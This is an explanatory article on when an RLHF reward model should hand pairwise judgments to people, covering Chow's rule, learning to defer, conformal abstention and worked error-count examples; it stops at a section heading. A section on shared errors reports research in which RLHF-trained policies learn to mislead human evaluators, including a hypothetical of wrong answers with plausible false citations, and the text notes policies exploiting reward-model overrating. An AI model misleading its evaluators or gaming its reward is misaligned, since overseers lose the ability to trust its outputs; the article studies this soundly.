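# When a reward model should hand a judgment to people: selective prediction, learning to defer and conformal abstention

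## What does it mean for a reward model to hand a judgment to a person?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of two texts people would prefer. Developers of large language models use it in place of human raters because training a language model takes far more judgments than people can supply. Its predictions are sometimes wrong. One remedy is escalation, in which the reward model declines the comparisons it is likely to get wrong and a person decides them instead.

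Three lines of research address when a model should hand a judgment to a person. Selective prediction studies classifiers that can abstain. Learning to defer compares the model's likely error with that of the person who would take over. Conformal methods use a set of human-labelled examples to prove a limit on the error rate. Much of this work assumes a fixed source of inputs, such as a stream of photographs or medical scans. But a reward model judges text from a language model that is being trained to produce whatever the reward model scores highly, so its inputs change during training.

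### The training loop

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) divides this procedure, known as RLHF, into stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on answers that people wrote. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's responses to the same prompt, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer, and developers fit a reward model to the annotators' choices. Finally, a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable. A penalty, usually the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, keeps the model from moving too far from its starting point. The KL divergence is the average, over the new model's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's new and old probabilities.

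We call the language model the policy. For each prompt, it defines a probability distribution over responses. The starting policy is π_0, and the policy after t rounds of training is π_t.

A developer can collect all the human labels in a single round, on responses from π_0. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) call this offline RLHF in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. In their periodic version, the developer collects new labels on the latest policy's responses at intervals, then refits both models from scratch. They refit every 400 batches of 64 prompts, or 25,600 comparisons. Their online version makes small updates to both models after every batch.

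Repeated labelling is nearly as old as the method. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a reward model retrained 19 times as labels came in during training. This mattered for summarization but not for simpler style tasks. Some production systems also work this way. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report 15 successive versions of Meta's social chat models, built in a cycle of deployment, new annotation, new reward models and a new chat model.

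*General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) defines a round of RLHF as training the reward model on the human preferences gathered so far, updating the policy to raise its reward, and sampling new pairs of responses from the updated policy. When the reward model compares these pairs, some of its verdicts are used directly in the policy update, and it hands the other pairs to people to judge.

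Escalation resembles active learning, in which a developer picks the pairs whose labels would improve the reward model most. Asghari and colleagues use uncertainty about rewards to pick those pairs. Escalation is mainly meant to get the current comparison right, though the developer can reuse the label for training afterwards.

### From two scores to three possible outputs

Most reward models give each response a single number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such numbers into a probability:

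P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose response A scores 3.2 and response B scores 1.8. The gap is 1.4, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−1.4)), or about 80%. If the reward model is right, four raters in five would pick A. A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a gap of about 2.2 gives 90%.

Comparison data can only determine the difference between two responses' scores, as Liu and colleagues point out, so adding 100 to both scores changes nothing. A score of 3.2 on its own therefore gives no information about uncertainty, and an escalation rule has to use the gap between the scores or some measure of uncertainty about that gap. This also complicates a popular way of measuring uncertainty, which is to train several reward models and see how far their scores spread. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM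 Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, observe that models can differ in their scores and still agree on every comparison. They use a pairwise reward model, which reads both responses together and estimates the gap directly.

A judge here is any automatic rater, whether a reward model or a language model prompted to compare responses. A judge that can escalate has three possible outputs, which are A, B, and "ask a person". This reject option is an old idea. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) traces it to Chow, who derived the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the relevant probabilities are known. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses a classifier f, which proposes an answer, and a selection function g, which returns 1 or 0. The system gives f's answer when g is 1 and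 "don't know" when g is 0. Usually g compares a confidence score with a threshold. The simplest version for a reward model accepts a verdict when the two responses' scores differ by more than a set amount.

When a reward model escalates a comparison, it leaves the comparison undecided until a person has reviewed it. This differs from calling a tie, which predicts that people would split evenly and which a training algorithm can use as it stands. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more generally that maximizing the average learned reward is not enough when its variance is large, and that in safety-critical settings uncertain preferences should lead to cautious behavior or human review.

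### Counting the errors

Take a developer who trains a policy in rounds of 20,000 comparisons. Rounds tend to be large because updating a language model is expensive, as *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) notes. Before the first round, annotators label 1,000 pairs of responses from π_0. The reward model never trains on these pairs. They form the calibration set, which the developer uses only to choose a threshold. The developer will tolerate 10% error among the verdicts that the reward model decides itself, and finds a threshold with these results:

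| | Judge's choice matches the human label | Judge's choice differs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Escalated | 240 | 160 | 400 |
| Total | 780 | 220 | 1,000 |

The escalated row records what the judge would have answered. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing measures of reward-model uncertainty, uses the same four counts and treats a verdict as confident when the intervals around the two scores do not overlap.

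Three ratios summarize the table:

- The acceptance rate is the share of comparisons that the judge decides itself, 600/1,000 or 60%.
- Selective risk is the error rate among those comparisons, 60/600 or 10%.
- Joint risk is the share of all comparisons that the judge both decides and gets wrong, 60/1,000 or 6%. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call it generalized risk.

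Joint risk equals selective risk multiplied by the acceptance rate, so a developer can lower joint risk just by escalating more comparisons. A poor rule that accepts 100 of 1,000 comparisons and gets 30 wrong has a selective risk of 30% but a joint risk of only 3%, half that of the rule above. Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for describing a system at a fixed threshold and joint risk for comparing methods across thresholds.

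For RLHF, the choice also depends on what happens to the escalated pairs. If people label all of them and we count those labels as correct, joint risk is the share of verdicts reaching the policy that are wrong. That is 6% of 20,000, or 1,200 a round. If the developer discards the escalated pairs to save money, only accepted verdicts reach the policy, and 10% of them are wrong.

Asking for fewer labels would be tempting, because at this threshold people must label 8,000 pairs a round. Asghari and colleagues needed fewer than 20,000 labels in total to match offline RLHF with 200,000, although a large reward model simulated the human choices in their experiments. The 10% is also only an estimate. With 600 accepted pairs, its standard error is about 1.2 percentage points, and conformal methods are designed in part to allow for this sampling error.

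The word "coverage" has more than one meaning in the literature. Geifman and El-Yaniv use it for the acceptance rate, which is 60% in the example. In conformal prediction, it is the probability that a set of candidate answers contains the true one. Suppose the judge returns one response when it accepts and both when it escalates. The set then contains the human's choice in 540 + 400 of the 1,000 cases, so coverage is 94%, which is one minus the joint risk. This figure depends on representing an escalation as a set of both responses. *Learn then Test* (2021) instead represents an abstention by the empty set and measures error only on the cases answered.

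Coverage has a third meaning in reinforcement-learning theory, where it concerns the policy, not abstention. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, say that a reference policy covers a new one when the density ratio stays below some constant for every prompt and response. This ratio is the response's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. A response whose probability rises from one in a million to one in a thousand has a ratio of 1,000. A judge could have high coverage in either of the first two senses on the starting policy's outputs even when the new policy is very poorly covered in the third sense.

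### Doubt that labels remove and doubt that they do not

A reward model's judgment may be uncertain because its training data included too few similar comparisons. Statisticians call this epistemic uncertainty, and more labels reduce it. The judgment may also be uncertain because people disagree, which is called aleatoric uncertainty and remains even with more labels.

*RewardUQ* sets out the standard way to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. The total variance of a label is the variance of the predicted probability across plausible models, which is the epistemic part, plus the average variance of the label within each model, which is the aleatoric part. Suppose half of the plausible models give A a 95% chance and the other half give it 5%. The average prediction is 50% and the total variance is 0.25, of which about 0.20 is epistemic. If every model instead predicts 50%, the total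 is still 0.25, but all of it is aleatoric. A threshold on the average prediction alone cannot distinguish the two cases. Xu and colleagues use only the epistemic part to decide which pairs to escalate to a stronger language model, because they reason that a better judge cannot do much about disagreement inherent in human preference. They suggest that the same rule could also be used to send the most uncertain pairs to human annotators.

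Annotators often disagree about which response is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. After setting aside cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found opposed preferences in 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreements they analyzed by hand came from things like length, format or an ambiguous prompt, while errors in the responses played a part in 14% and 24% of them, respectively. Reward model scores reflect little of this disagreement, so a wide score gap is weak evidence that people agree. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a large reward model, gave its favored response an average probability of 84% on pairs where annotators agreed and 76% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

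The counts in the table of 1,000 comparisons could come from a judge that always picks the response most people prefer. Suppose that nine people in ten favor the same response on each of the 600 accepted pairs, and six in ten on each of the 400 escalated pairs. If one person labels each pair, such a judge would produce exactly those counts on average. Two random annotators would agree on 70% of the pairs, about the rate that *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives as typical. Escalating a pair to one person would then make the training data a worse record of what most people want, because that person would side with the minority four times in ten.

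The table is equally consistent with the opposite explanation. People might all agree on each of the 400 escalated pairs, while the reward model does little better than guess because it has too little data. Each human label would then correct or confirm the model's verdict. To tell the two explanations apart, the developer would have to get several people to label the same pairs.

### A threshold from π_0, applied to π_t

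So far, the threshold has been applied only to responses from the policy it was chosen on. After the first update, the judge scores responses from π_1, and then from π_2. The 2019 paper on fine-tuning had already pointed out that the reward model undergoes a large distributional shift if the trained policy differs greatly from the initial one.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that its final reward model agreed with human choices on 74% of test pairs from the earliest models, 70% of pairs from models that returned the best of several samples, and 67% of pairs from RLHF-trained policies. Agreement fell even though the reward model's training data included all three kinds of pairs. The paper attributes the drop to better responses being harder to tell apart.

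An escalation rule can still work when pairs get harder. If the score gaps shrink as accuracy falls, more comparisons drop below the threshold and go to people, so selective risk may stay near 10%, though people have to label more pairs. The danger is in pairs where the reward model scores the worse response much higher, because these stay above the threshold and never reach a person. Training is likely to produce such pairs, since an update makes high-scoring responses more probable whether they are good or the reward model merely overrates them. The same 2022 paper found that its reward models were less well calibrated at high scores, and attributed this to a lack of training data there. A calibration set drawn from π_0 will also have few high-scoring examples. The developer in the example therefore has a threshold that meets the 10% tolerance on text the starting policy wrote, and has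 to decide whether to rely on it for text that training selected for scoring well with the same reward model.

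## When should the judge decline to answer, and when would a person do better?

The developer in the running example chose a threshold by fixing a tolerable error rate among the accepted verdicts. Chow's rule for abstaining starts from penalties instead. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) traces classifiers that can decline to answer back to at least a 1957 paper by Chow. The rule itself dates from 1970.

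### The cost of an error and the cost of asking

Suppose a wrong verdict costs the developer 1 and an escalation costs c. Let p be the probability that people prefer the response the judge has picked. If the judge answers, the expected cost is its chance of being wrong, 1 − p. If it escalates, the cost is c. Answering is the better choice when 1 − p ≤ c, which gives Chow's rule:

answer only if p ≥ 1 − c.

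The rule takes the cheaper option on every pair, so no other rule with the same information can have a lower expected cost. The number c is the price of a human label divided by what the developer would pay to prevent one wrong verdict. If those amounts are 50 cents and $2.50, c is 0.2, and the judge should answer only when p is at least 80%. If c is 0.5 or more, the judge should never escalate, because even a random choice between two responses is right half the time. Choosing c is the hard part in practice. In their survey of these methods, *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) warn that the choice depends heavily on context.

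Under the Bradley–Terry model, p equals σ(d), where d is the gap between the higher score and the lower one. Solving σ(d) ≥ 1 − c for d turns Chow's rule into a threshold on the gap:

d ≥ log((1 − c)/c).

For c = 0.2 the threshold is log 4, or about 1.39. The two responses that scored 3.2 and 1.8 in the earlier example have a gap of 1.4, just above the threshold, so the judge would decide between them. Halving c, the penalty for asking a person, to 0.1 raises the threshold to 2.20, and at c = 0.05 it is 2.94.

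In the table of 1,000 comparisons, the developer's threshold leaves 60 accepted errors and 400 escalations. With c = 0.2, the total loss is 60 + 0.2 × 400 = 140, compared with 220 for answering every pair and 200 for escalating every pair. The threshold gives a lower loss than either alternative for any c between 0.1 and 0.4.

All of this assumes that p is right, but the developer only has the judge's estimate of it. Suppose the reward model is overconfident, so that the true log-odds are half the score gap. A gap of 1.39 then means a probability of 67%, not 80%, and the correct threshold for c = 0.2 would be 2.77. The judge would wrongly keep every pair with a gap between 1.39 and 2.77, at error rates of 20% to 33%. The developer can easily repair this kind of miscalibration by estimating the factor of two from the calibration set and dividing every gap by it.

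Errors that vary from pair to pair are harder to fix. Suppose the reward model is well calibrated when both responses are short but overrates long ones, so that a verdict with a gap of 2 has an 88% chance of being right for short responses and a 60% chance when the favored response is long. No threshold on the gap alone can keep the short pairs with that gap and escalate the long ones. Pairs on which people are evenly divided pose the same problem. The Skywork reward model averaged 76% confidence on ties, and Chow's rule would accept a verdict at that confidence for any c above 0.24, even though people favor neither response.

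Chow's rule is less sensitive to calibration errors far from the threshold, 1 − c. If the judge reports 99% confidence and the true probability that it is correct is 90%, it should still answer at c = 0.2, because both figures are above 80%. The developer therefore needs good calibration mainly near the threshold, and extra calibration labels are worth collecting there.

### The trade-off between acceptance and risk

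A developer who cannot name a value for c can compare all the thresholds at once. They sort the calibration pairs from the widest score gap to the narrowest, accept them one at a time, and plot the error rate among the accepted pairs (the selective risk) against the share accepted (the acceptance rate). In the running example, the selective risk is 10% at 60% acceptance and 22% when the judge decides every pair.

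If score gaps were unrelated to errors, the curve would be flat at 22%. If every wrong verdict had a narrower gap than every right one, the risk would stay at zero until the judge had accepted 78% of the pairs, then climb to 22% as it accepted the rest. The curve's shape depends only on how well the gaps rank right verdicts above wrong ones. Halving every gap therefore leaves the curve unchanged, but a bias toward long responses makes it worse.

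Ruggieri and Pugnana describe two ways to pick a point on the curve. The developer can limit selective risk and accept as many pairs as possible, or set a minimum acceptance rate and minimize the risk. To accept 60% of pairs, for example, the developer sets the threshold at the 40th percentile of the gaps in the calibration set. The survey cites a theoretical analysis in which Franc, Průša and Voráček (2023) found that these two formulations and the cost-based one have similar optimal strategies.

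A limit on selective risk and Chow's rule can lead to different thresholds, because the limit constrains an average while Chow's rule applies to each pair. Suppose a judge accepts 600 of 1,000 pairs and gets 60 wrong, which meets the developer's target of 10% selective risk. If 25 of those errors are among the 100 accepted pairs with the narrowest score gaps, the error rate on those 100 pairs is 25%. With a penalty of c = 0.2 for asking a person, the developer should escalate them. That would cut selective risk to 35 errors in 500, or 7%, and the acceptance rate to 50%. A target of 10% selective risk is therefore looser than Chow's rule with c = 0.1, under which no accepted pair would have more than a 10% chance of error.

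Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the average selective risk over all acceptance rates. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this area as the training objective for a language model, whereas most alignment methods reward correctness or calibration. They report a substantially better trade-off than several other methods, including on tasks outside the training domain. A small area means confidence orders the cases well, but the developer still has to choose a threshold. Traub and colleagues' preference for joint risk when comparing methods also applies here, because the area averages selective risk.

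A network can also learn when to abstain. In SelectiveNet, which Geifman and El-Yaniv published in 2019, one output head makes the prediction and another determines whether to give it. Training minimizes the error on accepted cases while holding the acceptance rate near a target. This fits the network to the cases it will answer, which adding a threshold after training cannot do. The developer still sets the final threshold on held-out data, because confidence on the training examples is usually too high.

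A narrow score gap is a sign of what Ruggieri and Pugnana call ambiguity, where a case lies close to the boundary between two answers. They distinguish this from novelty, where a case lies far from the training data and the classifier may be confident without good reason. Methods for detecting novelty estimate how common an input is in the training distribution and abstain when it is too rare. For example, a reward model might give a wide gap to a pair in which one response uses a style that no annotator has seen. Chow's rule applied to the gap would accept that verdict, but a novelty test could send the pair to a person.

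### Comparing the judge with the person

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every escalation. This makes sense if the alternative to answering is to discard the case, or if people are equally reliable on all cases, but usually they are not. Learning to defer takes the person's reliability into account. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces it to research on abstention with a constant penalty, and credits Madras and colleagues (2018) as the first to include the human's decision in the penalty.

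The standard formulation comes from Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*. Let x be the input, y the correct answer, h(x) the judge's answer and m the person's. A second function, the rejector r, equals 1 if the system asks the person and 0 otherwise. The expected error of the whole system is

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y}·1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y}·1{r(x) = 1} ].

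The notation 1{…} means 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. Each input therefore adds the error of whoever decides it. To minimize L, the judge should pick the most probable answer, and the rejector should ask the person whenever

P(person is right | x) ≥ P(judge is right | x).

If each label also has a fee f, measured in errors, the judge should escalate only when the person is more likely to be right by at least f. Chow's rule is the special case in which the person is right with the same probability a on every input, so the expected loss from escalating is always c = 1 − a + f. For example, if people are right 85% of the time and the fee is 0.05, c is 0.2.

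Now suppose that people's accuracy varies around that 85%. The judge has a 52% chance of picking the better of two limericks about a cat, and people do hardly any better, at 55%. The judge has an 80% chance of picking the better of two answers to a tax question, but a reviewer who looks up the rule is right 95% of the time.

| | Limericks | Tax answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy | 52% | 80% |
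| Person's accuracy | 55% | 95% |
| Expected cost if the judge answers | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Expected cost if a person answers (fee 0.05) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Chow's rule, c = 0.2 | ask a person | judge answers |
| Deferral rule | judge answers | ask a person |

Chow's rule wrongly sends people the limericks, where they can add almost nothing, and leaves the tax answers to the judge, though people would halve the loss there. With 500 pairs of each kind, both rules would request 500 human labels. Chow's rule would leave 325 errors (225 on the limericks and 100 on the tax answers). The deferral rule would leave 60 fewer, or 265 (240 on the limericks and 25 on the tax answers).

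The example assumes that the developer knows how accurate people are on each kind of pair. A rejector has to estimate that accuracy before anyone has looked at the pair.

### Learning where people do better

The most direct approach, which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2019, is to train the judge and a second model that predicts whether a person would be right. The system then defers to the person when the person's estimated accuracy is higher than the judge's. Mozannar and Sontag agree that this gives the optimal rule if both estimates are good enough, but they object that the judge cannot adapt to the person's strengths.

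In one example, the cases fall into two groups. A person classifies the larger group perfectly. A linear classifier could handle the smaller group well, but no single straight line separates the classes in both groups. A classifier trained alone will compromise between the groups and probably do badly on each. Training it together with the rejector, which decides when to defer, allows the classifier to specialize in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the person.

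Joint training needs a loss that a computer can minimize. L counts errors, so small changes to the network usually leave it unchanged and give training no direction to follow. Mozannar and Sontag replace it with a smooth substitute, known as a surrogate loss. They add one output to the network for "ask the person", next to the outputs for the possible answers. A softmax function turns all the outputs into positive shares s that sum to 1. For each training example, the loss is

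−log s(y) − 1{m = y}·log s(ask).

The first term trains the network to give the correct answer, as usual. The second term applies only when the person is right, and it rewards the network for deferring to the person.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that this loss is consistent. If the developer could minimize its expected value over all possible functions, the resulting judge and rejector would make the same decisions as the ones that minimize L. At the minimum, the share for each answer is its true probability divided by 1 + a, and the share for asking is a/(1 + a), where a is the person's accuracy on that input. For the tax answers, a is 0.95, so the shares are 0.80/1.95 = 0.41 for the better-supported answer, 0.10 for the other and 0.49 for asking. Asking has the largest share, as it should. (The calculation leaves out the fee, which the method can include as an extra cost.)

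Consistency guarantees the right choice only with unlimited data and a network that can represent any function. A reward model trained on a few thousand comparisons has neither, so its rejector can still make the wrong choice. According to Mozannar and Sontag, the loss that Madras and colleagues used lacks even this guarantee.

Joint training may also be unattractive for a reward model because it puts less weight on accuracy for pairs that a person will handle, so the model would be a poor substitute if the labeling budget ran out. Many developers also already have a judge they do not want to retrain. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this two-stage version, in which the predictors are fixed and only the router that chooses among them is learned. The loss for using a predictor is 1 if it is wrong, plus a penalty for using it.

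Cortes and colleagues point out that routers, which assign each input to a predictor, tend to favor whichever predictor is best on most inputs. Suppose the reward model is the right choice for 95% of pairs. A router that never asked anyone would then choose correctly 95% of the time but miss every pair that needed a person. Cortes and colleagues propose training losses that correct for this imbalance and report better results than an earlier two-stage method on image classification and on routing questions among language models of different sizes. They did not test human reviewers, whose answers are less predictable than a fixed model's.

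A developer who pays for labels also needs to know how large the person's advantage is, and the softmax version can estimate this poorly. Rearranging its formula gives the person's accuracy as a = s(ask)/(1 − s(ask)). A share of 0.49 corresponds to an accuracy of about 96%, but a real network can produce a share of 0.6, which would correspond to an impossible accuracy of 150%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, avoid this by making each output a separate yes-or-no classifier. One of these directly estimates the probability that the person will be right, which always lies between 0 and 1. They prove that the new loss is calibrated as well as consistent. However, the probabilities of the different answers no longer have to sum to 1, and performance may suffer when data are scarce or one class is much more common than the others.

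Even a calibrated rejector is uncertain about some inputs. In *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, Fang and Nalisnick (2026) let the rejector return "defer", "do not defer", or both when the evidence is inconclusive. They found that using this uncertainty led to safer decisions on tasks ranging from images to hate speech. For the limericks, where people and the judge differ by three percentage points, a rejector would probably return both options. The developer could then keep the judge's verdict to save money or, to be cautious, ask a person.

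*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes a simpler method that requires no training. The method builds a set of plausible labels around the model's prediction and accepts the prediction if the set contains only one label. Otherwise it picks a suitable human expert, using records of the mistakes each one tends to make. The decision to escalate depends only on the model's uncertainty, as in Chow's rule, and not on the experts' reliability, so this method would also send the limericks to a person.

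### What it means for the person to be right

These methods learn from examples that contain both the person's answer and the correct one. That is straightforward for chest X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis. In preference data, the human label usually serves as the correct answer, and the developer has nothing else to check it against.

If we treat one annotator's choice as the truth, a judge that always picks the response most people prefer will never do worse on average than a person. Suppose a share q of annotators, at least half, prefers response A. A judge that always picks A will match a randomly chosen annotator with probability q. A second annotator will match the first with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is never higher than q. If nine people in ten prefer A, the judge scores 90% and the second annotator 82%. If six in ten do, the scores are 60% and 52%. By this standard, a perfect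 rejector would gain nothing by escalating to a person.

The developer can instead define the correct answer as the majority's preference. A single annotator is then right with probability q, and the judge is right whenever it has identified the majority's choice. Under either definition, asking one person helps only when the judge has not identified the majority's choice. This supports Xu and colleagues' decision to escalate only when uncertainty is epistemic.

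Asking several people helps most when they largely agree. If each annotator matches the majority nine times in ten, a vote among three is right 97% of the time. If each matches it only six times in ten, three votes raise the accuracy from 60% to 65%, and five raise it to 68%. Resolving the closest pairs this way will therefore take many labels per pair.

To estimate people's accuracy, the developer has to pay for more reliable labels to check their answers against on a sample of pairs. These could come from a vote among several annotators or from one reviewer with more time and expertise.

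### A case in which people do better

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built such a standard for a difficult kind of comparison in their benchmark *TASTE*, published in August. They asked ten AI safety researchers to judge research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The researchers also rated their confidence.

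Before discussion, a researcher's preference matched those of the researchers in the other pair 53% of the time, which is close to chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% when counting only preferences held with strong confidence. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only confident preferences between proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. On the resulting 92 pairs, they estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time.

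The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. Almost all the others scored within the range expected by chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, so the size of the human advantage is uncertain.

The deferral rule favors asking a researcher about these pairs if the label costs less than 0.17 of an error, but that threshold is based on the 77% figure, which applies to pairs selected for human agreement. Baig and colleagues could select those pairs only after researchers had read the proposals, discussed them and reported their confidence. A rejector has to decide before any of that happens. If it sent an ordinary pair to one researcher for a quick verdict, the 53% figure would be the better guide, and the label would be worth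 very little.

Based on the discussions, Baig and colleagues attribute 17% of the disagreements to one researcher having misread the proposal, 6% to confusing text and 9% to one researcher not knowing about relevant earlier work. More time or a second reader could resolve many of these. They attribute another 23% to different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalize, and 21% to different views of what makes a proposal valuable. A careful reading would probably not resolve those disagreements.

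Some of the models' failures also looked fixable. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told the human researchers not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 affected pairs. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% with little reasoning to 60% at its highest reasoning setting.

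A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong argued that neither the researchers nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. By the commenter's estimate, researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models used few tokens and could not search the web. This is a fair criticism of TASTE as a measure of the best that people or models can do, but ten minutes per response would be a long time for a developer buying labels by the thousand.

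### When the judge has caught up

Much of people's advantage over a model judge may come from the judge being a general-purpose model. In Evans (2026), *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Leading models agreed only weakly with the experts, and telling the models to act as a scientist barely helped. A fairly small reward model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models and matched the consistency of human peer reviewers. Once a judge agrees with experts as often as they agree with each other, one more expert label adds little on a typical case.

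AI already outperforms experts on some other research tasks. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how efficiently models design and interpret machine-learning experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half the computing power of the best human expert to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard working paper in which former journal editors usually preferred AI-written reviews to those of well-paid experts. Neither result measures how well a model chooses between two responses, but they show that a developer cannot assume a person will judge better just because the task requires expertise, and that an estimate of the human advantage can go out of date with the next model release.

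### Errors that people and the judge share

Training can also change the person's accuracy. A policy rewarded by a judge trained on human choices may learn to make mistakes that people do not notice. Wen and colleagues found evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave evaluators limited time to check models' answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems. Evaluators were more likely to accept wrong answers from models that had been through RLHF, even though RLHF had not made the models better at the tasks.

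Suppose the same thing happens to the tax answers. On responses from π_0, reviewers are right 95% of the time and the judge 80%. After several rounds of training, the policy writes wrong answers with plausible citations, and hurried reviewers are right only 75% of the time. If the judge is still right 80% of the time, escalation now adds errors. A rejector trained on the old responses would keep escalating, because none of its examples include a reviewer misled by a false citation.

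The judge may well get worse too. A reward model learns from the choices of people like these reviewers, so it is likely to overrate the same answers. Comparing its verdicts with theirs would then show high agreement and miss the problem. Asking more reviewers would not help if they all had the same time limit. To find out whether the judge had got worse, the developer would need some responses whose quality can be checked another way, such as code that can be tested or tax answers that a specialist has had time to verify.

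## What do conformal methods promise about the verdicts that are not escalated?

Conformal methods use calibration counts, such as the developer's 60 errors among 600 accepted verdicts, to prove a limit on future errors. The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration pairs together with the new ones would not change their joint distribution, but it requires no assumption about the judge's accuracy. In this section, all the pairs come from the starting policy, π_0, and the same pool of annotators labels them.

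### Split conformal prediction with two responses

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing conformal prediction in the late 1990s. The split version keeps the calibration data separate from the training data. It returns a set of candidate answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability. For a comparison between responses A and B, the developer chooses a tolerated miss rate α and takes three steps:

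1. Score each calibration pair by 1 minus the probability that the judge gave to the human's choice. If the judge gives A 80%, the score is 0.2 when the human chose A and 0.8 when the human chose B.
2. Sort the n scores and find the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Call this score q. With n = 1,000 and α = 0.05, k is 951.
3. For a new pair, return every response to which the judge gives a probability of at least 1 − q.

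Suppose q is 0.7, so that a response needs a probability of at least 30% to enter the set. If the judge gives A 80% and B 20%, the set is {A} and the judge decides. If it gives them 60% and 40%, the set is {A, B} and the pair goes to a person. The judge therefore accepts a verdict when its confidence is above 70%. (The set can also be empty, but only if q is below 0.5. That happens when the judge could meet the target without escalating anything.)

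The guarantee follows from a counting argument. Imagine placing the new pair's score, computed from the label a person would give it, in order among the 1,000 calibration scores. If the pairs are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places. The set misses the human's choice only if the new score is above q, the 951st smallest calibration score. The new score must then be in one of the last 50 places, which has a probability of 50/1,001, or just under 5%. In general,

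P(the set misses the human's choice) = (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The judge's accuracy does not enter into this argument. A poor judge produces a larger q and so escalates more pairs.

When q is above 0.5, the miss rate equals the joint risk, as in the earlier calculation of coverage. A 5% limit then allows 49 accepted errors among the 1,000 calibration pairs. The developer's threshold results in 60 accepted errors, and the method would choose it for a limit of 61/1,001, or 6.1%.

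These limits apply to the average joint risk over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. The threshold from any one set has a true joint risk a little above or below that average. With 1,000 calibration pairs and a limit of 5%, the standard deviation of the true risk is about 0.7 percentage points, so a developer could easily end up with a joint risk of 5.5%.

### Conformal risk control

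Some errors are worse than others, so a developer might assign a loss of 1 when the judge prefers medical advice that could injure someone, and 0.2 when it prefers the weaker of two jokes. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the conformal guarantee to graded losses like these. The loss must be bounded and must never increase as the rule becomes more cautious.

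Let λ be the confidence that the judge needs to accept a verdict, L_i(λ) the loss on calibration pair i, and B the largest possible loss. An escalated pair has a loss of zero. The developer picks the smallest λ for which

(L_1(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B stands in for the loss on the new pair, which is still unknown. If every error has a loss of 1, the rule allows 49 accepted errors at α = 0.05, the same number as split conformal prediction.

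The proof compares this threshold with λ′, the smallest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 pairs is at most α. The developer could compute λ′ only by knowing the new pair's loss. Because λ′ does not depend on the order of the pairs, exchangeability implies that the new pair's expected loss at λ′ is at most α. The developer's actual threshold uses B in place of the new pair's loss, and B is at least as large as that loss, so the actual threshold is at least as strict as λ′. A stricter threshold cannot increase the loss, so the limit also holds for the actual threshold.

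*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Yadkori et al., 2024) applies this approach to language models. The system samples several answers to a question, measures how well they agree, and declines to answer when agreement falls below a calibrated threshold. This limits how often the model both answers and hallucinates. The equivalent for a judge is a limit on joint risk, which is how often the judge both issues a verdict and gets it wrong.

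### Joint risk can hide a high error rate

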